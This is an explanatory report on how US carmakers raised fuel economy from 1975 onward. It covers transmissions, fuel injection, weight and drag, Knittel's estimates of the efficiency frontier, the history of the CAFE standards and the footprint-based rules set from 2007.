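Carmakers reduced the fuel wasted by automatic transmissions by adding lock-up torque converters. A torque converter connects the engine to the transmission through oil, which one bladed wheel pushes against another. This lets the car stand still with the engine running, but the two wheels never turn at quite the same speed, and the slippage wastes fuel as heat. A lock-up converter has a clutch that joins the wheels mechanically once the car is cruising, which stops the slippage and saves a few percent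 of fuel, mostly on the highway.

Packard had sold a transmission with this feature in 1949, and Chrysler reintroduced it on a large scale for 1978. Until it became common, many buyers avoided the loss by choosing manual transmissions, whose share of new vehicles rose from 23.0 percent in 1975 to 34.6 percent in 1980. That share fell to 26.5 percent in 1985 as automatics improved.

### Fuel injection and electronic control

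A carburetor uses the suction of air rushing through a narrow passage to draw in fuel. It is simple and cheap, but it can't keep the mixture of fuel and air steady as the engine warms up, speeds up or climbs a hill, and it distributes fuel unevenly among the cylinders. Engineers compensated by supplying extra fuel. Electronic injection meters the fuel through valves that a small computer opens for a few thousandths of a second, which usually cuts fuel use by a few percent. The computer can also adjust the timing of the spark so that each charge of fuel and air burns when it does the most work.

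Bendix, an American supplier, developed an electronic fuel injection system in the 1950s, and Chrysler sold it on a few dozen cars before abandoning it. Bosch in Germany took up the patents and began producing its own version in 1967, for Volkswagens that had to meet American pollution limits. In 1975, 4.1 percent of new vehicles had fuel injection, and European imports made up much of that share. Cadillac began offering a Bendix system the same year.

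Pollution limits also drove the later spread of fuel injection. A three-way catalytic converter removes hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides together, but only if the engine receives almost exactly the amount of air needed to burn its fuel. Bosch and Volvo solved this for California's 1977 models by placing an oxygen sensor in the exhaust. The computer used the sensor's readings to inject more fuel or less. When federal limits on nitrogen oxides tightened for 1981, other carmakers needed similar control. Some used electronically adjusted carburetors for a while.

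EPA names stricter emission standards as an important reason carmakers adopted fuel injection, and Greene lists multi-point injection and electronically controlled combustion among the main pollution-control technologies. Better mileage was largely a by-product. Fuel injection also spread too late to explain the early mileage gain, since only 6 percent of new vehicles had gasoline injection in 1980, though nearly all did by 1990.

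### Lower drag

Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so a smoother shape saves the most fuel on the highway. Downsizing reduced air resistance because a narrower, lower car has less frontal area. Carmakers then began to round off corners, slope windshields and fit bumpers flush with the body. Ford's 1983 Thunderbird made the rounded look familiar to American buyers, and Audi's 100 of the same period had about a quarter less drag for its frontal area than many sedans then on sale.

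Cutting aerodynamic drag by 10 percent saves roughly 2 percent of fuel in mixed driving. Better tires also saved fuel by losing less energy as they flexed. EPA's series tracks neither improvement. Both probably contributed less than reductions in weight and engine size, particularly before 1980, when most American cars were still box-shaped.

### Lighter cars or better technology?

Multiplying each year's average mileage by average weight in tons roughly separates the effect of better technology from that of lighter cars. This gives ton-miles per gallon, which measures how much weight a vehicle can move one mile on a gallon. By EPA's figures, it rose from 26.6 in 1975 to 31.0 in 1980 and 34.8 in 1985, a gain of 31 percent over the decade. The improvement was fairly steady, whereas all the weight loss came before 1980.

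Lighter vehicles account for between a third and a half of the fuel saving between 1975 and 1985. Average fuel use fell by 2.9 gallons per 100 miles. Weight reduction would explain 1.5 gallons of that if fuel use fell in strict proportion to weight, but the engineering rule of thumb gives about 1.0 gallon. The lower figure is more realistic because air resistance does not fall in proportion to weight.

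Cutting power helped raise mileage in the first five years but not over the decade as a whole. Vehicles had 3.4 horsepower per 100 pounds in 1975, 3.2 in 1980 and 3.5 in 1985. The average 1980 model took 15.6 seconds to reach 60 miles an hour, compared with 14.1 seconds in 1985 and 7.5 in 2024. After 1980, weight and power both rose a little, but mileage still improved by 11 percent, so better technology must have produced that part of the gain.

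Klier and Linn (2008), in *New Vehicle Characteristics and the Cost of the Corporate Average Fuel Economy*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reach a similar conclusion from data on individual models. For models that GM, Ford and Chrysler sold in every year from 1975 to 1984, they calculated what average mileage would have been if each model had kept its 1975 mileage and only sales had changed. This average barely changed, so a shift in sales toward the more efficient existing models explains little of the increase. Weight and power each fell by about 25 percent between 1975 and 1982, which explains "much of" the early increase. New technology became more important later.

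Klier and Linn included only models that were on sale throughout the period, so their comparison of sales leaves out both imports and Detroit's new small cars, such as the Omni. Buyers who traded a large Chevrolet for a Honda raised the national average without affecting this sample. Klier and Linn also had to estimate mileage for 1975 to 1977 from other characteristics of the cars. They report that Greene, in studies published in 1987 and 1991, likewise found only a small effect from the sales mix and attributed about half of the gain to technology.

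Other accounts give very different proportions. *Increased Automobile Fuel Efficiency*, a 1982 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, attributed most of the gain to downsizing. DeCicco and Gordon (1993), in *Steering with Prices*, attributed most of the gain up to 1990 to technology, and wrote that vehicle size had changed little while acceleration had improved. The dates explain some of the disagreement. The Office of Technology Assessment was writing just after the steepest fall in weight, and by 1990 carmakers had added another decade of engine and transmission improvements.

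How much of the remaining gain came from technology depends on how technology is defined. A car that still seats five but weighs 600 pounds less can be classed as either smaller or better designed. MacKenzie counts weight saved through materials and layout as technology, and finds that technology improved by an average of 5 percent a year between 1975 and 1990. Ten years at that rate would cut fuel use by 40 percent. The average sedan or wagon used 41 percent less fuel per mile in 1985 than in 1975, so by this definition technology could account for nearly all of the gain. MacKenzie and Heywood (2015), in *Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009*, note that earlier estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely.

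Greene cites a 1995 calculation by Greene and Fan that avoids this difficulty by keeping the car's weight fixed at 4,000 pounds. Mileage at that weight rose from 15 to 25 mpg in about twenty years, a 67 percent improvement without lighter construction. The 31 percent rise in ton-miles per gallon by 1985 suggests that carmakers had made about half that progress in the first decade.

### Invention or adoption?

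Carmakers achieved nearly all of the mileage gain by adopting existing technology. Front-wheel drive, lock-up converters, five-speed transmissions, diesels and fuel injection had all been on sale somewhere before 1975, and smaller engines and lower axle ratios required no invention. The nearest thing to an important new invention was the computer-controlled engine with an oxygen sensor, which engineers developed to clean up exhaust.

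Adopting fuel-saving technology took a great deal of engineering. A company that had built only rear-wheel-drive compacts needed a new body, engine mounting, transmission and suspension to build a front-wheel-drive one, and new factories for most of those parts. Annual investment by GM, Ford and Chrysler, in 1980 dollars, rose from an average of $6.7 billion in 1968–77 to $10.5 billion in 1979. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the fundamental limit on mileage had always been what companies thought people would buy, rather than technology. Cars that got 50 mpg were already on sale in 1982.

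New cars averaged 14.2 mpg in the 1973 model year, and mileage began to improve after the 1973 oil crisis, before the car standards took effect in 1978 (DeCicco 1992, *Savings from CAFE*).

Even known technology spread slowly. EPA tracked seven technologies, including front-wheel drive, lock-up torque converters and fuel injection, and found that they took 15 to 20 years on average to go from about 1 percent of new cars to their highest share. Individual companies often moved faster, but they started at different times. The ten years Congress allowed were therefore short for re-equipping the entire industry, though long enough for each company to redesign most of its models.

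### Two engines that failed

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel without a spark. It needs no throttle, so it wastes less energy at light loads. A diesel car could get up to 25 percent more miles per gallon than a gasoline car with the same performance, although much of that advantage came from diesel fuel, which contains about 15 percent more energy per gallon than gasoline. The most efficient vehicle on the American market in 1980 was a diesel Volkswagen Rabbit, at 40.3 mpg.

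GM used diesel engines to raise the mileage of its large cars. In 1978 its Oldsmobile division began selling a diesel V8 based on one of its gasoline engines. Diesels need much higher compression, and the cylinder-head bolts often stretched or broke. GM also left out a filter to separate water from the fuel, so rust damaged many of the injection pumps. Owners sued, and GM dropped the engine after 1985.

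Diesels rose to 6 percent of new vehicles in 1981 and fell to 0.9 percent by 1985. GM's diesel failures damaged their reputation, and cheaper gasoline also made it harder to recover a diesel's higher purchase price. Diesels had never raised average mileage much. In 1980 they reduced the fuel use of new vehicles by less than 1 percent because so few people bought them.

Cadillac designed its V8-6-4, introduced for 1981, to run like a smaller engine when the driver needed little power. A computer held the valves of two or four cylinders closed, and the remaining cylinders worked harder and more efficiently. But the electronics of the time were too slow to switch smoothly. The cars hesitated and jerked, many owners had the system disconnected, and Cadillac withdrew it from most of its models after one year.

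Shutting off cylinders was a sound idea, and carmakers returned to it when they had faster computers. The share of new vehicles with gasoline engines that do this rose from 0.8 percent in 2005 to 16.6 percent in 2021.

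## Where did better technology go while the standards stood still?

After 1985 carmakers kept learning to get more work from a gallon of gasoline, but they used most of the improvement to make vehicles faster and heavier. In 2006 the average new vehicle weighed about as much as in 1975 and had 60 percent more power. It got slightly fewer miles per gallon than in 1987.

| New cars and light trucks | 1987 | 1997 | 2006 |
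|---|---|---|---|
| Average mpg, estimated for real driving | 22.1 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Weight, including a 300-pound load | 3,220 lb | 3,727 lb | 4,142 lb |
| Horsepower | 118 | 169 | 219 |
| Seconds to reach 60 mph | 13.1 | 11.0 | 9.7 |

### How the standards came to a halt

When the car standard reached 27.5 mpg in the 1985 model year, only Chrysler's fleet could meet it, according to Time. Ford's cars averaged 25.9 mpg and GM's 25.1, so Ford could be fined up to $80 million and GM up to $400 million. Both asked NHTSA for a lower standard. The Department of Transportation proposed to grant the request, and the Heritage Foundation's *Why Auto Mileage Rules Should Be Relaxed* supported the proposal.

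Chrysler objected to weakening the standard because it had already paid to redesign its cars. In an August 1985 newspaper advertisement, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *History of Fuel Economy*, the company argued that "CAFE protects American jobs" and that a weaker standard would leave American firms short of efficient cars in the next energy crisis. NHTSA cut the 1986 standard to 26.0 mpg anyway. Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, proposed a tombstone with the words "Here lies America's energy policy". According to Judge Ginsburg's opinion, Chrysler also filed a brief in the consumer groups' lawsuit asking the D.C. Circuit to send the rule back to the agency, but the court upheld the rule.

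Chrysler also had a commercial reason to want the higher standard, which the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1989) explained. A standard that limited GM's and Ford's sales of large cars would raise the price of those cars. Chrysler, whose fleet averaged better mileage than the standard required, could then sell more of its own.

Crude oil prices collapsed in early 1986, and NHTSA kept the standard at 26.0 mpg for 1987 and 1988. Time's *Fuelishness* called the decision "a break for GM and Ford". The agency set the 1989 standard at 26.5 mpg. Transportation Secretary James Burnley complained that CAFE standards "cause serious economic distortions in the marketplace" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Chrysler said that it would exceed 27.5 mpg regardless and that a meaningful gasoline tax would make such rules unnecessary. The Christian Science Monitor's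 *Backsliding on auto mileage* cited Chrysler's forecast as evidence that Congress had set a realistic goal.

GM could have come close to 27.5 mpg in 1989 too. Its cars had averaged 27.6 mpg the year before, and it projected 27.2 for 1989. NHTSA still set the standard at 26.5 and explained why in *Passenger Automobile Average Fuel Economy Standards, Model Year 1989* (1989), which rejected a petition from two consumer groups. GM had been losing market share with a product plan built around the 27.5 mpg standard. NHTSA reasoned that GM had to be able to offer larger engines and roomier interiors to win customers back, even though these would lower its mileage somewhat.

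The consumer groups had argued that GM could improve both power and mileage by using engines with four valves per cylinder. Extra valves let air and exhaust flow more freely, so a small engine can produce as much power as a bigger one. GM already sold such an engine, the Quad 4, in three models. NHTSA agreed that it saved fuel but found that GM didn't have time to put it in more cars for 1989. Carmakers later adopted multi-valve engines widely. They could either make the engine smaller or keep its size and sell the extra power.

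Late changes to the standards also gave companies less reason to invest in saving fuel. The Federal Trade Commission economists pointed out that new technology can take several years to engineer, so companies need to know a standard well in advance and believe it will survive until it takes effect. NHTSA issued the 1986 and 1989 standards on September 30 of the preceding calendar year, just as the new models were going on sale.

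The car standard returned to 27.5 mpg for 1990, largely because oil imports were rising, and it stayed there for two decades. In 1990 Senators Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, and Slade Gorton, a Washington Republican, sponsored a bill to raise the standards for cars and light trucks by 40 percent over ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee passed it, but opponents blocked it with a filibuster. Bryan was still arguing for higher standards in March 1991, citing the news from the Persian Gulf as a reason to use less foreign oil.

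When the Clinton administration later began work on higher standards for light trucks, Congress stopped it with a rider, a condition attached to the Department of Transportation's annual spending bill. The rider barred the department from using its funds to "prepare, propose, or promulgate" new standards, according to ACEEE, an energy-efficiency research and advocacy group. Congress passed the rider every year from 1995 to 2000, covering fiscal years 1996 to 2001, though Lattanzio and colleagues count the freeze as lasting through fiscal 2002.

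### Measuring the efficiency frontier

Flat mileage could mean that carmakers had stopped improving their technology, or that they were using the improvements for something else. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) tested these explanations by estimating how mileage changed over time for a vehicle of fixed weight and engine power. The estimates track the efficiency frontier, which is the best fuel economy that a given year's technology allows at a given weight and power.

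Knittel, an economist at MIT, assembled about 27,000 records covering nearly every model subject to CAFE from 1980 to 2006. Each record gives a model's laboratory mileage, weight, horsepower and torque (the engine's turning force). A 3,000-pound car got roughly 10 mpg more in 2006 than in 1980, a gain of about 45 percent. But the 2006 car also had a more powerful engine, so comparing mileage at equal weight understates how much the technology improved.

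To hold weight and power fixed together, Knittel fitted an equation to cars and another to light trucks:

ln(mpg) = Tₜ + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque) + controls + error

Because the equation uses logarithms, each β is an elasticity, the percentage change in mileage that accompanies a 1 percent change in weight, horsepower or torque. Tₜ is a year effect, a separate constant for each model year, measured relative to 1980. The controls include diesel engines, manual transmissions and, in some versions, turbochargers and the manufacturer.

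The year effects measure the frontier because the other terms already account for weight and power. In any one year, a carmaker that spends a fixed amount on each car can raise its mileage only by making it lighter or less powerful. The elasticities describe that trade-off, and a year effect shifts all of it up or down. If T is higher in 2006 than in 1980, a car with the same weight, horsepower and torque goes farther on a gallon. The difference comes from improvements across the market, such as better combustion, more gears, smoother bodies and tires that waste less energy.

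Knittel left engine size out of the equation because getting the same power from a smaller engine is one of the improvements the year effects should capture, and holding size constant would hide it. The year effects follow the average model at a given weight and power, not the best one, so they also rise when weaker companies catch up with the leaders.

### What a 10 percent cut does

For cars, Knittel's main model gives an elasticity of fuel economy of −0.419 with respect to weight and −0.262 with respect to horsepower. The effect of torque is small and uncertain. Suppose a car weighs 3,000 pounds, has 150 horsepower and gets 28 mpg.

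| Change | Multiply mileage by | New mileage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less weight | 0.9^−0.419 = 1.045 | 29.3 mpg |
| 10 percent less horsepower | 0.9^−0.262 = 1.028 | 28.8 mpg |
| Both | 1.045 × 1.028 = 1.074 | 30.1 mpg |

Knittel reports slightly lower gains, 4.2 percent for weight and 2.6 percent for horsepower, because he reads them directly from the coefficients, a shortcut that works well for small changes.

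Knittel's estimate of the weight effect is smaller than the engineers' rule of thumb because the rule assumes that a lighter car gets a smaller engine. Knittel holds horsepower constant, so the lighter car also accelerates faster. MacKenzie held acceleration constant instead and found that cutting weight by 10 percent reduces fuel use by about 7 percent.

### Faster cars instead of thriftier ones

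Mileage rose by 15 percent from 1980 to 2006, but Knittel estimates that it could have risen by nearly 60 percent if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels.

The size of the potential gain depends partly on how the estimates are converted to percentages. Knittel's year effects for cars in 2006 are differences in logarithms, ranging from 0.485 to 0.522 across six versions of the equation. An effect of 0.485 means a gain of e^0.485 − 1, or 62 percent, and 0.522 means 69 percent. MacKenzie makes this conversion and reports about 65 percent. The summary of an earlier draft, NBER's *Automobiles on Steroids* (2009), gives "nearly 50 percent", which is close to the unconverted logarithms.

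New vehicles averaged 25.8 mpg in laboratory tests in 2006. Knittel calculated that they would have averaged 33.1 mpg with the same technology if weight and power had stayed at 1980 levels, and 36.6 mpg if light trucks had also kept their small 1980 share of the market. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported a potential of 37 mpg from the same research, a figure that apparently includes both changes.

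In cars, most of the diverted progress went into power. Between 1980 and 2004, average horsepower rose by 80 percent and average weight by 12 percent. By Knittel's elasticities, the added power lowered mileage by about 14 percent and the added weight lowered it by about 5 percent. Better technology alone would have raised car mileage by 61 percent, but the added power and weight cut that gain to about 31 percent. The actual gain was about 20 percent. Part of the remaining gap comes from the decline of diesels and manual transmissions. The year effects behind the 61 percent estimate also describe the models on offer, which differ from the mix that people bought.

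Light trucks changed even more. Their average horsepower rose by 99 percent and their weight by 26 percent between 1984 and 2004.

Carmakers got this extra power from smaller engines. Among the car models on sale, average engine size fell from 3.4 litres in 1980 to 3.2 in 2006, while average horsepower rose from 111 to 247. Multiple valves helped, as did variable valve timing, which adjusts when the valves open to suit driving conditions. According to engineering studies that Knittel cites, multiple valves save 2 to 5 percent of fuel and variable valve timing saves 2 to 3 percent. By 2006, nearly 70 percent of vehicles also had at least five gears.

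MacKenzie calculated how much of the technical progress in cars went into saving fuel in each period. From 1975 to 1980 the share was above 100 percent, meaning that fuel use fell by more than the estimated improvement in technology could explain. In 1980–85, while the standard was still rising, the share dropped to about half, and the rest of the progress went to other uses. The share kept falling, and in 1995–2000 it was negative because the average new car used more fuel than before. By 2005–09, with gasoline prices rising, it had recovered to about 75 percent.

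MacKenzie and Heywood estimate that carmakers achieved about 80 percent of the potential fuel savings between 1975 and 1990, but only 34 percent between 1990 and 2009. In the later period, new safety, comfort and convenience equipment added about 135 kilograms to the average car. Offsetting that weight used technology that could otherwise have cut fuel use by 6 percent, and faster acceleration used more.

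### How fast did the frontier move?

Knittel's year effects, averaged over periods, show that technological progress in cars slowed sharply after 1985. The figures below come from the version of the equation he used for his own averages.

| Period | Cars, gain per year | Light trucks, gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1985 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 1985–1990 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
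| 2000–2006 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Whole period | 1.87% | 1.79% |

Some of the slowdown was probably unavoidable. Front-wheel drive, lock-up torque converters and four-speed transmissions spread quickly in the early 1980s and were close to standard by 1990, so carmakers could not repeat those gains. Gasoline also became about 30 percent cheaper in real terms between 1980 and 2004. Knittel finds that car technology advanced faster in years when gasoline was expensive and the standard was rising, but high prices and rising standards overlapped so much that one can't tell from the slowdown alone which mattered more.

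### Did better technology simply cost more?

The year effects would overstate progress if carmakers had spent more each year on fuel-saving equipment. A 2006 car might get better mileage than a 1980 car of the same weight and power because its maker had paid for a more expensive engine, even if engineers had learned nothing new. Knittel had no data on what each car cost to build, so he used substitutes for that data to test this possibility.

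He added each model's price relative to others in the same year, then its inflation-adjusted price, and finally compared luxury brands with the ordinary brands of the same companies, such as Lexus with Toyota. If extra spending explained the gains, the year effects should have shrunk considerably. The 2006 effect for cars fell from 0.511 to 0.483, 0.500 and 0.460 in the three tests, so the estimated gain stayed between 58 and 65 percent.

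This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a car's price also reflects its brand, its upholstery and the maker's profit, and a company could have spent more on the engine while saving money elsewhere. The distinction between better engineering and higher spending matters less for the question of where technology went, since the company could have used the better engine to save fuel in either case.

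Knittel also checked whether the trade-off between mileage, weight and power had changed. In one test, he estimated the elasticities from 1980–82 models alone and applied them to later cars, which gave a potential gain of 53 to 86 percent by 2006, depending on the form of the equation. In another, he compared each 2006 car with the four most similar cars from 1980 and found a gain of 61 percent. Those matches can't all have been close, since the average 2006 model had more than twice the horsepower of the average 1980 one, but the result agrees well with the main estimate.

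### What the estimate leaves out

Knittel's estimate holds weight and horsepower fixed, so it misses the weight that carmakers saved through better materials and layouts, and improvements that let a car accelerate faster with the same weight and power. MacKenzie counted both and estimated progress in cars at 3.0 percent a year from 1980 to 2006, expressed as a reduction in fuel used per mile. Knittel's figure, expressed the same way, is 1.9 percent. By MacKenzie's measure, carmakers diverted even more technology from saving fuel than Knittel found.

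Some engineering estimates are much lower. Lutsey and Sperling (2005), in *Energy Efficiency, Fuel Economy, and Policy Implications*, used yearly fleet-wide averages instead of data on individual models. Their results imply that mileage could have risen by 12 percent between 1987 and 2004 if size, weight and acceleration had not changed, while Knittel's imply about 22 percent. Knittel attributes the gap to their rough stand-ins for engine efficiency, air drag and tire resistance. Errors in such measures tend to push the estimated effects toward zero. This explanation is plausible, and most other estimates are closer to Knittel's. A 2007 review by An and DeCicco, which MacKenzie cites, found estimates from 1.0 to 3.8 percent a year, mostly between 1.5 and 2.2.

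Lutsey and Sperling nevertheless agree with Knittel about where the technology went. They conclude that since the mid-1980s carmakers had used innovation to make vehicles larger and more powerful and to add amenities, while fuel economy stayed constant.

Starting the comparison in 1980 makes the lost mileage look larger, because new vehicles were unusually light and slow that year. Few buyers in 2006 would have accepted such weak acceleration. A rough calculation with Knittel's elasticities suggests that vehicles with the average weight and power of 1975 and the technology of 2006 would have got 35 to 40 percent more miles per gallon than the 1980 fleet. That is still more than twice the actual gain of 15 percent.

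Knittel's figures show what was technically possible. He does not estimate what buyers would have paid or how much they valued the extra power, and he does not claim that Americans would have bought the 1980-style fleet.

### Innovation without a rising standard

Car technology kept improving at about 1.5 percent a year through the 1990s even though the car standard did not increase, so carmakers did not need a rising standard to innovate. But they had little reason to use these improvements to save fuel once gasoline was cheap and their fleets met the standard. Knittel told Automotive Fleet that he found little fault with the companies because there had been "no incentive to put technologies into overall fuel economy".

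The fixed standard still limited how far mileage could fall. NHTSA lowered the 1989 standard because it expected GM to use the lower requirement to sell bigger engines and larger cars. But a company that already met 27.5 mpg could use every later efficiency improvement to add power or size without breaking the law.

Bryan's bill would have required a 40 percent increase in fuel economy over ten years. That is 3.4 percent a year, about as fast as the technology frontier for cars had moved in the early 1980s. Between 1990 and 2000 the frontier moved by only about 16 percent. To comply, carmakers would have had to more than double their rate of progress, make vehicles lighter and less powerful, or do some of both.

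In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences found that carmakers still had plenty of unused technology. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the Academy estimated that cost-efficient improvements could raise the mileage of cars by 12 to 27 percent and of light trucks by 25 to 42 percent, with no loss of performance or safety.

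## How did carmakers respond to the standards set from 2007 on?

Carmakers responded mainly by selling smaller gasoline engines with turbochargers and direct fuel injection, and transmissions with more gears. Hybrids and battery-electric cars added a good deal after about 2020. New vehicles averaged 19.3 mpg in real driving in the 2004 model year and a record 27.2 in 2024, according to EPA. Leaving out cars that plug in, the 2024 average was 25.6. (EPA has revised its series over the years, and now puts the 2006 average at 20.1 mpg instead of 21.0.)

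### New rules for trucks, then for everything

The National Academy of Sciences' 2002 study, which found so much unused technology, also criticized how the standards worked. Most of its committee concluded that the smaller, lighter cars of the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 extra traffic deaths in 1993. Greene, a committee member, dissented. The committee suggested lower targets for heavier vehicles, so companies would have less reason to comply by shrinking their cars.

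NHTSA began with light trucks, whose standard had been 20.7 mpg since 1996. A 2003 rule raised it to 22.2 mpg for 2007, and a 2006 rule aimed for 24.0 mpg by 2011. The 2006 rule also introduced footprint as a basis for targets, as the revision log in NHTSA's *Automotive Fuel Economy Reports* shows. Footprint has an advantage over weight because a weight-based target rises whenever a company makes a vehicle lighter, which cancels much of the reward for doing so.

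Gasoline was getting more expensive, and mileage began to improve before Congress acted. In December 2007 the Energy Independence and Security Act (EISA) required cars and light trucks together to average at least 35 mpg by 2020. They had averaged 26.6 mpg in 2007, as Lattanzio and colleagues report, so the law called for an increase of about 2.1 percent a year. Knittel estimates that technical progress in 2000–2006 was 1.4 percent a year for cars and 1.8 percent for light trucks. At that pace, carmakers could get most of the way to 35 mpg if they stopped adding weight and power.

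NHTSA and EPA's 2010 rule raised the CAFE average to 34.1 mpg by 2016, and their 2012 rule planned further increases of about 4.5 percent a year through 2025, according to NRDC, an environmental group. That was more than twice as fast as the efficiency frontier had been moving. NHTSA projected that the industry would have to pass 35 mpg in 2017, three years before EISA's deadline.

### Why carmakers agreed

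The companies had fought higher standards for two decades, but in 2009 they were in no position to continue. Production for the American market fell to 9.3 million vehicles in the 2009 model year, the lowest since EPA's records began in 1975. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy at the end of April and GM on June 1. Both depended on federal money, and the government took a stake of about 60 percent in the reorganized GM. President Obama announced the plan for joint standards in May, between the two filings.

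California was the other source of pressure. The Clean Air Act allows the state to set its own vehicle emission limits if EPA grants a waiver, and other states may copy them. California had passed a law in 2002 to limit greenhouse gas emissions from cars, and more than a dozen states had followed or planned to. Carmakers sued to stop these rules and lost in federal court in Vermont in 2007. The Supreme Court's decision on greenhouse gases that year also made federal limits likely. Carmakers could expect some limit on carbon dioxide whatever they did, and a single national limit was much easier to plan for than separate federal and state limits.

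Both joint rules followed agreements among the government, California and the companies. California agreed to treat a car that met EPA's standards as meeting its own. When Obama announced the second round in July 2011, 13 carmakers with over 90 percent of American sales supported it. They could keep building "a single light-duty national fleet", in the words of NHTSA's summary of the 2012 rule.

The companies also won concessions. From 2017 to 2021, car standards would rise by 3.8 or 3.9 percent a year, but light-truck standards by only 2.5 to 2.7 percent, because NHTSA accepted that big pickups need to carry and tow heavy loads. Companies could earn extra credit for hybrid pickups and for devices whose fuel savings the laboratory test does not measure. The steepest increases were set for 2022–2025, and the agencies promised to review them before they took effect. Carmakers' support in 2011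 is weak evidence that they thought the 2025 targets achievable, because they could still contest the later increases.

### Where 54.5 mpg came from

The 2012 rule's famous figure of 54.5 mpg by 2025 came from EPA's limit on greenhouse gases, and no CAFE standard ever required it. EPA expected the limit to average 163 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. Burning a gallon of gasoline produces about 8,890 grams, so a car emitting 163 grams per mile would travel 54.5 miles on a gallon. A fleet would average 54.5 mpg only if companies met the whole limit by burning less fuel.

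EPA and NHTSA did not expect carmakers to meet EPA's limit through fuel economy alone. Companies could meet part of it by reducing leaks of air-conditioner refrigerants, which are powerful greenhouse gases, but this saves no gasoline. NHTSA projected a CAFE average of 48.7 to 49.7 mpg for 2025, a range based on two forecasts of which vehicles people would buy. Its standards for 2022–2025 were provisional, and it called them "augural".

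There was the same confusion about the 2010 rule. American Machinist's *Car, Truck Fuel Economy Standards Rise Again* reported that the rule raised the combined standard to 35.5 mpg by 2016, but that figure was the equivalent of EPA's limit of 250 grams of CO2 per mile. The CAFE figure was 34.1 mpg.

The 2012 projection of 49 mpg assumed that cars would make up 67 percent of new vehicles in 2025 and light trucks 33 percent. EPA's preliminary data for 2025 show almost the reverse, with 35 percent cars and 65 percent trucks. For that mix, NHTSA's 2012 projections for each class give a combined CAFE requirement of 44 or 45 mpg instead of 49. EPA's limits of 143 grams of CO2 per mile for cars and 203 for trucks would average about 182 grams, equivalent to 49 mpg instead of 54.5. Neither calculation accounts for growth in vehicle size within each class.

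### Working out a footprint target

A vehicle's target depends on its footprint through a formula with four parameters, a, b, c and d, which NHTSA sets for each model year. The regulation, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, rounds the result to the nearest hundredth of a mile per gallon:

target = 1 ÷ MIN[MAX(c × footprint + d, 1/a), 1/b]

The expression c × footprint + d is a fuel allowance in gallons per mile, which grows by c with each extra square foot. MAX and MIN return the larger and the smaller of two values, which keeps the target from going above a for the smallest vehicles or below b for the largest.

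The Honda Fit, a small hatchback, had a footprint of 40 square feet. NHTSA's published examples for 2025 imply that c was about 0.00037 and d about 0.0012 for cars. The Fit's allowance is 0.00037 × 40 + 0.0012 = 0.016 gallons per mile, or 62.5 mpg. That is above the ceiling of 61.1 mpg for cars, so the Fit's target was 61.1 mpg.

The Chevrolet Silverado, a large pickup, had a footprint of 67 square feet. For trucks, c was about 0.000402 and d about 0.00337. Its allowance was 0.000402 × 67 + 0.00337 = 0.0303 gallons per mile, or a target of 33.0 mpg. The Silverado could use 85 percent more fuel per mile than the Fit.

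A company's standard is the harmonic average of the targets of everything it sells in a fleet, and no single model has to meet its own target. If a company sold equal numbers of the Fit and the full-size Chrysler 300, whose target was 48.0 mpg, its standard would be 53.8 mpg. If it sold three Chryslers for every Fit, the standard would fall to 50.7 mpg.

Under the 1975 law, a company could raise its average fuel economy by selling more small cars. Under the footprint system, that also raises the standard the company must meet, so it gains little and has to improve the vehicles themselves. In that sense the new standards were more technology-forcing than the old ones. They also gave companies less reason to keep vehicles small, and the average footprint grew from 48.9 square feet in 2008 to 51.5 in 2024. In December 2025 NHTSA proposed recalculating the footprint curves as well as lowering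 them.

### What carmakers put in their vehicles

The table gives each technology's share of all new vehicles in EPA's data.

| Technology | 2010 | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline direct injection | 8.3% | 50.3% | 79.5% |
| Turbocharged gasoline engine | 2.6% | 19.4% | 44.4% |
| Eight or more gears | 0.2% | 15.3% | 53.7% |
| Continuously variable transmission, except in hybrids | 7.2% | 21.0% | 20.8% |
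| Cylinder deactivation | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Stop-start, except in hybrids | Not tracked | 9.4% | 57.6% |
| Mild hybrid | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Strong hybrid | 3.8% | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| Plug-in hybrid | – | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Battery-electric | – | 0.5% | 7.2% |

Direct injection sprays gasoline straight into the cylinder, whereas older systems mixed it with air before it entered. This lets the engine control combustion more precisely. The fuel also cools the air in the cylinder as it evaporates, making it less likely to ignite too early. Early ignition, called knock, limits how much an engine can compress the mixture.

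That makes direct injection work well with a turbocharger, which uses exhaust pressure to force more air into the engine. The extra air lets the engine burn more fuel and produce more power when the driver needs it. The rest of the time it works as a small engine, with less friction and a wider throttle opening. Carmakers could therefore replace a six-cylinder engine with a turbocharged four-cylinder one. The average gasoline engine shrank from 188 cubic inches (3.1 litres) in 2010 to 159 (2.6 litres) in 2024, while the average power of gasoline vehicles rose from 214 to 247 horsepower.

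Extra gears keep the engine closer to its most efficient speed. Six-speed transmissions peaked at 60 percent of new vehicles in 2013 and fell to 8 percent by 2024, as companies moved to eight, nine and ten speeds. A continuously variable transmission has no fixed gears. It usually has a belt or chain running between two pulleys that can widen or narrow, so the ratio changes smoothly. Manual transmissions once saved fuel compared with automatics, but by 2024 modern automatics were generally more efficient, and fewer than 1 percent of new vehicles had a manual.

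Use of cylinder deactivation, which had failed in Cadillac's V8-6-4, peaked in 2021. The spread of four-cylinder engines probably explains some of the decline since then, because a small engine gains less from shutting off some of its cylinders. Stop-start systems turn the engine off when the car stops and restart it when the driver releases the brake.

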